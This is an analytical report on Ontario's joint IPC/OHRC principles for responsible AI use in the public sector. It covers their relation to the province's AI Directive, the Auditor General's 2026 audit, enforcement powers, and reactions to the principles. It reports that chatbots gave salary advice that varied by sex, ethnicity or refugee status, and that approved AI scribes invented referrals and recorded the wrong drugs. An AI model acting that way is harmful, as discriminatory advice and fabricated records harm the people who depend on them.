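A general account of how language models predict text helps make a system understandable, but for the system to be explainable, an applicant under investigation needs to know why it picked out her file. The OHRC said in 2024 that a broad description of the types of information in an assessment does not show people how the system used their own data.

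The agency may meet the traceability standard, depending on how strictly we read it. The agency must be able to collect a thorough account of how the system operates, which "can include" training data and settings. "Can" suggests that these are examples, so good logs might be enough. But in their letter, the two commissioners say the documentation should account for the models, the training and validation data, and the monitoring.

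The visibility standard is harder to avoid, because institutions "must" be transparent about the sources of any personal data used in training. A model trained on much of the public web has almost certainly taken in personal data, and an institution cannot disclose sources it does not know. Read strictly, the standard would rule out most commercial language models, even for routine office work. The IPC and OHRC probably did not intend that, but they offer no exception.

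The Principles say that vendors should design and describe their products so that institutions can understand the outputs. Guidance for public bodies cannot compel a software company to do this, so an institution would have to rely on its contract. It could ask for notice of model updates, access for testing, and confidential disclosure to a regulator. The IPC argued in 2024 that school boards could cite common technical standards when negotiating with software companies. Binding rules would give institutions more leverage, because a vendor can more easily refuse a request based on voluntary guidance.

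Despite the secrecy, the agency can test for discrimination by submitting the same benefit file many times, changing only the applicant's name or country of birth, and comparing the suggestions. In 2025, the OHRC cited findings that ChatGPT and Claude advised people to negotiate for lower salaries depending on their stated sex, ethnicity or refugee status. This kind of test does not require access to training data. Not knowing that a system discriminates is no defence under the Code, and if an organization cannot test a high-risk system, the impact assessment advises it to consider the same steps as if the system did discriminate.

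An applicant still could not learn from such tests why the model selected her file. Amnesty International recommends against opaque systems in high-risk settings such as social security fraud detection. For this use, the agency would do better with a simpler model whose factors it can list and check.

### Accountable

Institutions should have a governance structure with clear roles. At the outset, they should assess risks to privacy and human rights, as well as risks from the algorithm itself. They should name one or more people to oversee each system and to pause or retire it if its outputs become unsafe or it is no longer valid or reliable. Discrimination is not a separate ground for a pause, though the safety principle covers it. The Dutch case suggests choosing someone whose budget does not depend on the money the tool recovers.

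The governance structure should include a human-in-the-loop, but this does little good if the person sees only a score. Dutch officials couldn't access the information behind a family's risk score, so they had no good way to question it. In the invented example, a reviewer would face 360 flags, 260 of them wrong, and would need the underlying facts to identify the errors. The OHRC asked in 2024 for procedures that would let staff retrieve this information or perform the task by hand. Adding a reviewer also does not relieve the institution of responsibility. OHRC policy director Juliette Nicolet said in *Interview on Principles for the Responsible Use of AI in Ontario* (2026) that neither a human nor a machine can be exempt.

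Institutions should document their choices about design and use. For the fraud tool, this would include why the agency treated mismatched names as suspicious and who approved the threshold. The Principles set no specific retention period, but the OHRC noted that people have one year to apply to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could therefore destroy evidence before a claim arrived.

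The right to challenge is less clear than in the IPC's 2024 draft, under which individuals "must" be able to challenge the accuracy of decisions about them and seek recourse. Under the joint Principles, groups and communities "should" be meaningfully informed of design and application choices that affect them, and have a chance to challenge those choices and the results. Institutions still "must" have a mechanism to receive and respond to challenges about how a system reached a decision, but the Principles do not require this mechanism to be able to reverse the decision.

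The new right for groups is valuable because individuals can rarely detect adverse impact discrimination. Each of the 80 wrongly flagged minority applicants sees only her own letter, while the agency has the error rates. The right will be of little use unless the agency publishes those rates or at least shares them with the community.

Staff should be able to report non-compliance to an independent oversight body without fear of reprisal. An agency can promise not to punish them, but it cannot give them legal protection that outlasts a change of management. The IPC pointed out in 2024 that the whistleblower clause in Bill 194 covered only provincial institutions and breaches of FIPPA. It would not protect a school board employee who reported a discriminatory AI system. The IPC had proposed confidentiality for whistleblowers under EDSTA and fines of up to $5,000 for retaliation, but EDSTA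 contains no fines.

The last demand is that institutions be subject to review by an independent body with authority to enforce all six principles and order corrective action. No institution can meet this demand by itself. It can hire an outside auditor, but it can also ignore the auditor's advice or end the contract. Only the legislature can create a body with power over the institution, and it gave EDSTA no independent overseer.

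The wording comes almost unchanged from the IPC's 2024 proposal for the statute, where it made more sense because the proposal was addressed to the legislature. In guidance for institutions, it is effectively a renewed request for legislation. Until the legislature acts, an agency can only keep its records in order and cooperate with existing regulators, each of which has its own mandate. Amnesty International blamed the failure of oversight in the Dutch affair partly on this kind of division among regulators and partly on the lack of binding human rights oversight.

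## How the principles fit with the government's AI directive, and how they have been received

When the Principles came out, Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies already had to follow the government's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* (the Directive), which took effect on December 1, 2024. Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, issued the Directive and must approve any change. The original text was still in place in April 2026. Officials must review the Directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by the start of December 2026.

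### What the Directive requires

The Directive covers any AI that a ministry or agency builds, buys or finds free online and uses for a policy, program or service. It does not cover hospitals, universities, school boards or municipalities. In exceptional circumstances, Management Board can exempt a program that submits a business case.

A ministry that wants to use AI must:

1. document the problem it wants to solve and determine whether AI is justified
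2. identify the risks
3. assess them and give the use a risk level
4. apply controls in proportion to that level
5. monitor the use, report on it and keep the assessment up to date

The Directive gives ministries the risk-based approach that the Principles lack, but only in outline. It does not define its risk levels or match them to particular controls, and it leaves further detail to internal policies.

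Every year, ministries must report how they use AI, and the risks involved, to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, and work with it to publish a list of the uses. They must disclose when people are dealing directly with AI, such as a chatbot, or when AI is involved in a decision about them, and give those people a way to ask about it. Agencies have the same duties to the public, but they report to the ministry responsible for them and set up their own approval processes. Deputy ministers and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The Directive contains no penalties and gives no outside body the power to enforce it.

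### The commissioners' comparison

Kosseim and Patricia DeGuire, chief commissioner of the Ontario Human Rights Commission, compared the Principles with the Directive in their January 2026 letter to Michelle DiEmanuele, the Secretary of Cabinet. They wrote in the letter, which the commission published, that the Principles would complement the Directive and make it more specific "without adding burden to users".

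| Matter | Directive | Principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | AI must benefit the people of Ontario | No separate principle |
| Whether to use AI at all | Use must be justified, and proportionate to a defined problem | No general test |
| Testing | The system must work as intended throughout its life | Independent standards, and evidence from real settings and diverse communities |
| Safety | Mainly the security and privacy of data | Also health, economic security and the environment, with shutdown of unsafe systems |
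| Equality | Respect for the Code and the Charter, informed by affected communities | Substantive equality, with active steps against bias |
| Records | Risk assessments and lists of uses | Also the model, its data and its performance |
| Challenging a decision | Existing appeals only | A review, or a human decision maker where the risk is high |

The commissioners explained that they had no separate principle of beneficial purpose because the public interest underlies all six of their principles. But a ministry that wants a chatbot mainly because other ministries have one would struggle with the first step of the Directive, even if the chatbot was accurate, safe and fair enough to satisfy the Principles.

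In their letter, the commissioners interpret "independent testing standards" in the Principles to mean that institutions must verify performance themselves in real operating conditions, rather than rely on a vendor's assurances. They still name no standard. Elsewhere, they overstate what the Principles require. For instance, they describe impact assessments as a requirement, but the Principles say only that institutions "should" carry them out.

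They also compared the Principles only with the Directive's own six principles, not the detailed duties that follow, so they did not discuss the clearest disagreement between the texts. The Principles call for review and a human alternative, but the Directive specifies that its channel for questions about AI "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". If a ministry refuses someone a benefit, that person must use whatever appeal already exists. The Directive does not stop a ministry from also offering both, but doing so would add to the ministry's burden.

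### How well the government follows its own rules

The best evidence on how the Directive works in practice is Ontario Auditor General Shelley Spence's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 12, 2026). Spence examined January to November 2025, before the Principles existed, so she assessed the government against the Directive.

Her most serious finding under the Directive concerned the Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to check people's identities before they can use government services online. The ministry relied on two test reports from the vendor. One covered 214 people and described that group as "too small". The other tested whether the system could detect impostors, but only with people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The product was proprietary, and the ministry could not see how it reached its decisions. The ministry had not challenged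 the reports and had no plan to run better tests or watch for bias after launch.

214 people are too few, because an ethnic group that made up 5% of them would have had only about 11 members. Even if the system had accepted all 11, its true rejection rate for that group could be as high as about 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

Spence attributed the requirement for representative testing to the Directive, but the Directive's published text does not mention it. She probably took it from the playbook or workbook that the government wrote to help ministries comply. If so, the ministry already had instructions about as specific as the Principles and did not follow them. More detailed principles would not have solved that problem, because the weakness was in checking compliance. Spence also noted that the ministry had not yet set responsibilities, guidelines or timelines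 for tracking AI projects once a steering committee had endorsed them.

The ministry accepted Spence's recommendation. It said it had since planned a phased launch with tests on diverse users, and that people could verify their identities in person instead. Spence has not checked these claims and will follow up in two years.

She also found that 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and that a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of those sites as unsafe. Only 3% of staff had taken the government's optional course on responsible AI. The ministry told her it had since blocked high-risk sites.

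#### The approved AI scribes

The audit also covered AI scribes, for which Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had compiled a list of 20 approved vendors. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a patient and a clinician, and medical professionals assessed the notes the systems produced. All 20 systems made errors. Nine invented information, such as a referral that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate for ordinary visits, but they show that an approved vendor's system could still produce inaccurate notes.

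These vendors could qualify because accuracy counted for 4% of the points, a presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have earned 407 of the 530 points, and only 371 were needed. Supply Ontario declined to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores and require bias test results in future. A hospital that chose from this list without doing its own testing would not have met the "valid and reliable" principle.

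### What the regulators can enforce

The Principles are not binding. The law firm Torys concluded in *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) that they do not necessarily create additional legal obligations. But the IPC and OHRC say the concepts in them "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI, so an institution that ignores them takes a risk. Di Sauro and Kulinich also advised clients in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026) that the Principles are non-binding but will inform the regulators' work. How much the Principles matter to an institution depends on which laws apply to it.

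| Rules | Who must follow them | Who can act on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | No one | No one, unless the conduct also breaks a law |
| Directive | Ministries and provincial agencies | The government itself; the Auditor General can report |
| FIPPA | Provincial institutions, including hospitals and universities | The IPC, which can issue orders |
| MFIPPA | Municipal institutions, including school boards and police services boards | The IPC, with wider powers from January 1, 2027 |
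| The Code | Public bodies, and private employers, landlords and service providers | The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, when someone brings a claim |

Bill 194 created EDSTA and strengthened FIPPA. The Ontario Bar Association's *Recent Amendments to FIPPA* dates the FIPPA changes to July 1, 2025. Institutions must now report certain privacy breaches. They must also prepare privacy impact assessments, as Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report* explains. Provincial institutions must therefore by law do one of the three assessments that the Principles recommend, while the human rights and algorithmic assessments remain voluntary. The IPC can also review how an institution handles personal information and order it to stop or change a practice that breaks FIPPA's privacy rules. Kosseim made recommendations in the McMaster case, which came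 before these changes.

The IPC still has to base an order on a breach of FIPPA. Suppose a university buys an admissions tool without testing it. The IPC could intervene if the tool collected more personal information than the university needed, or if the university had skipped its privacy impact assessment. It could not order a test merely because the Principles call for one.

Lerners' *Amendments to MFIPPA and FIPPA Passed* notes that municipal institutions did not get the same rules in 2025. Bill 97, a budget bill, extends similar rules to them. It received royal assent on April 24, 2026 (Gallant, Marshall and Mee, 2026, *Ontario Updates its Freedom of Information Legislative Frameworks*). From January 1, 2027, municipal institutions must write a privacy impact assessment before collecting personal information, and update it before any significant change in how they use that information.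 WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* says the IPC can ask to see the assessment. The law firm Hicks Morley adds that the IPC will gain express authority to review municipal institutions. Open Council's *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIA) required for provincial institutions* lists school boards, police services boards and libraries among the bodies that must prepare assessments. These include the bodies most likely to consider AI tools such as tutoring software or facial recognition.

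The government may not comply even if the IPC issues an order. Woodward (2026), in *Ontario transparency watchdog warns government is dodging its orders*, reported the IPC's warning that the provincial government was evading its orders more often. The main example involved access to records about a government grant fund, not AI, but if the IPC struggles to get records released, it could also struggle to get an AI system switched off.

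The OHRC has less direct power. In their letter, the commissioners say it acts through education, policy development, public inquiries and litigation. The Human Rights Tribunal, not the OHRC, rules on discrimination claims, and it can award compensation and order an organization to change its practices. In the earlier example, an applicant wrongly flagged by the fraud tool could bring a claim, and the OHRC could seek to intervene in the case or investigate the agency's practices more widely.

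The Principles could carry some weight at such a hearing. If a party asks, the Code requires the Tribunal to consider any policy that the OHRC has formally approved under the Code. It is not clear that the Principles count as one. If they do not, an applicant could still cite them as evidence of what a careful institution would have done, but the Tribunal could give them little weight.

### Press, academic and legal reactions

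Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence* presented the Principles as a response to government delay, describing the two bodies as "leapfrogging" the government's efforts. Kosseim told the outlet that her office had already received a number of complaints about AI and that institutions urgently needed to be reminded of their existing obligations. She also hoped for binding regulations "sooner rather than later". DeGuire defended acting early, arguing that prevention is better than cure.

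Kosseim's description of the Principles as a reminder is only partly right, because institutions that follow them will have to do more than the law requires. The provisions on lawful authority and non-discrimination restate existing law, but FIPPA does not give people a general right to have a human make a high-risk decision instead of a machine, or require AI systems to meet independent testing standards.

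Law professor Teresa Scassa took a view similar to that of Global News. She wrote that the Principles fill a gap left by the province's delay, and saw "no obvious movement" on the regulations that EDSTA needs. She also sees the joint publication as a sign that AI does not fit within any one regulator's jurisdiction. She expects both bodies to face complaints about AI, and noted that the IPC had already looked into exam proctoring, AI scribes, and campus vending machines with face detection. Christopher Parsons of the IPC went further in April 2026, calling EDSTA an "empty shell".

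The government has continued to consult. Its web page *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, current in August 2026, still described requirements for the broader public sector as under consideration. The page named EDSTA, the Directive and the list of AI uses as parts of the province's Trustworthy AI Framework, but not the Principles. The ministry's replies to the Auditor General also refer to the Directive but not the Principles. However, Supply Ontario promised to review the IPC's guidelines when it next buys AI scribes, a modest sign of the regulator's influence.

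Law firms have mostly advised clients to take the Principles seriously even though they are not legally binding. Miller Thomson's *New principles for AI use in Ontario* suggests that organizations "may be well advised" to consider them because Canada still has no AI-specific regulation. Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) credits the Principles with setting "clear expectations", which is generous because they leave many key terms undefined. Institutions can tell what kind of evidence the regulators want, but not how much of it they would need to provide.

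Accounts differ on whether the Principles apply to private companies. Global News reported that they are also meant to help the private sector, and Torkin Manes' *New Framework for Canadian AI Governance* presents them as guidance for organizations in general. Lerners and DWW's *Joint principles for responsible use of AI released* describe them as expectations for public-sector institutions. The opening of the Principles supports this narrower reading, where the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission refer to adoption by the public sector and the broader public sector.

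The two regulators differ in their power over private companies. The Code applies to private employers, so the OHRC could draw on the Principles when it examines a company's hiring software. DeGuire told Global News that AI in hiring was a growing risk, and the OHRC said that the government's planned AI regulations for public institutions would also serve as an example to the private sector. The IPC has no general authority over private companies, whose handling of customers' data mostly falls under federal law. The Principles will affect companies that sell AI to public institutions mainly through their contracts.

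### The national resolution on AI in health

The same six principles now appear in a national resolution, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), which calls on everyone involved with AI in health to follow all six. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted it in Ottawa on September 15, 2026, and announced it on October 29.

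The resolution's preamble lists Ontario's Principles among recent guidance that also includes documents from Alberta, British Columbia and Yukon. It does not name the Ontario text as the source of the resolution's six principles, but the Ontario list was probably the model. The labels are the same and only the order differs, with privacy first in the resolution. This is the clearest sign so far that the Principles have had influence outside the province.

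The regulators asked for more than Ontario's two bodies could ask of institutions. They want governments to adopt or amend laws so that AI in health meets all six principles, and to make governance frameworks a legal requirement for everyone who develops, buys or uses such systems. They also called on developers to know where their training data came from and ensure that they obtained it lawfully, which would make it easier for hospitals to meet the transparency principle.

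Like the Principles, the resolution does not bind governments or developers. The regulators committed to coordinating enforcement where possible, but they can enforce only the privacy laws they already oversee. The resolution comes from privacy regulators alone, so it does not commit human rights commissions elsewhere in Canada to the joint approach that Ontario's two bodies have taken.
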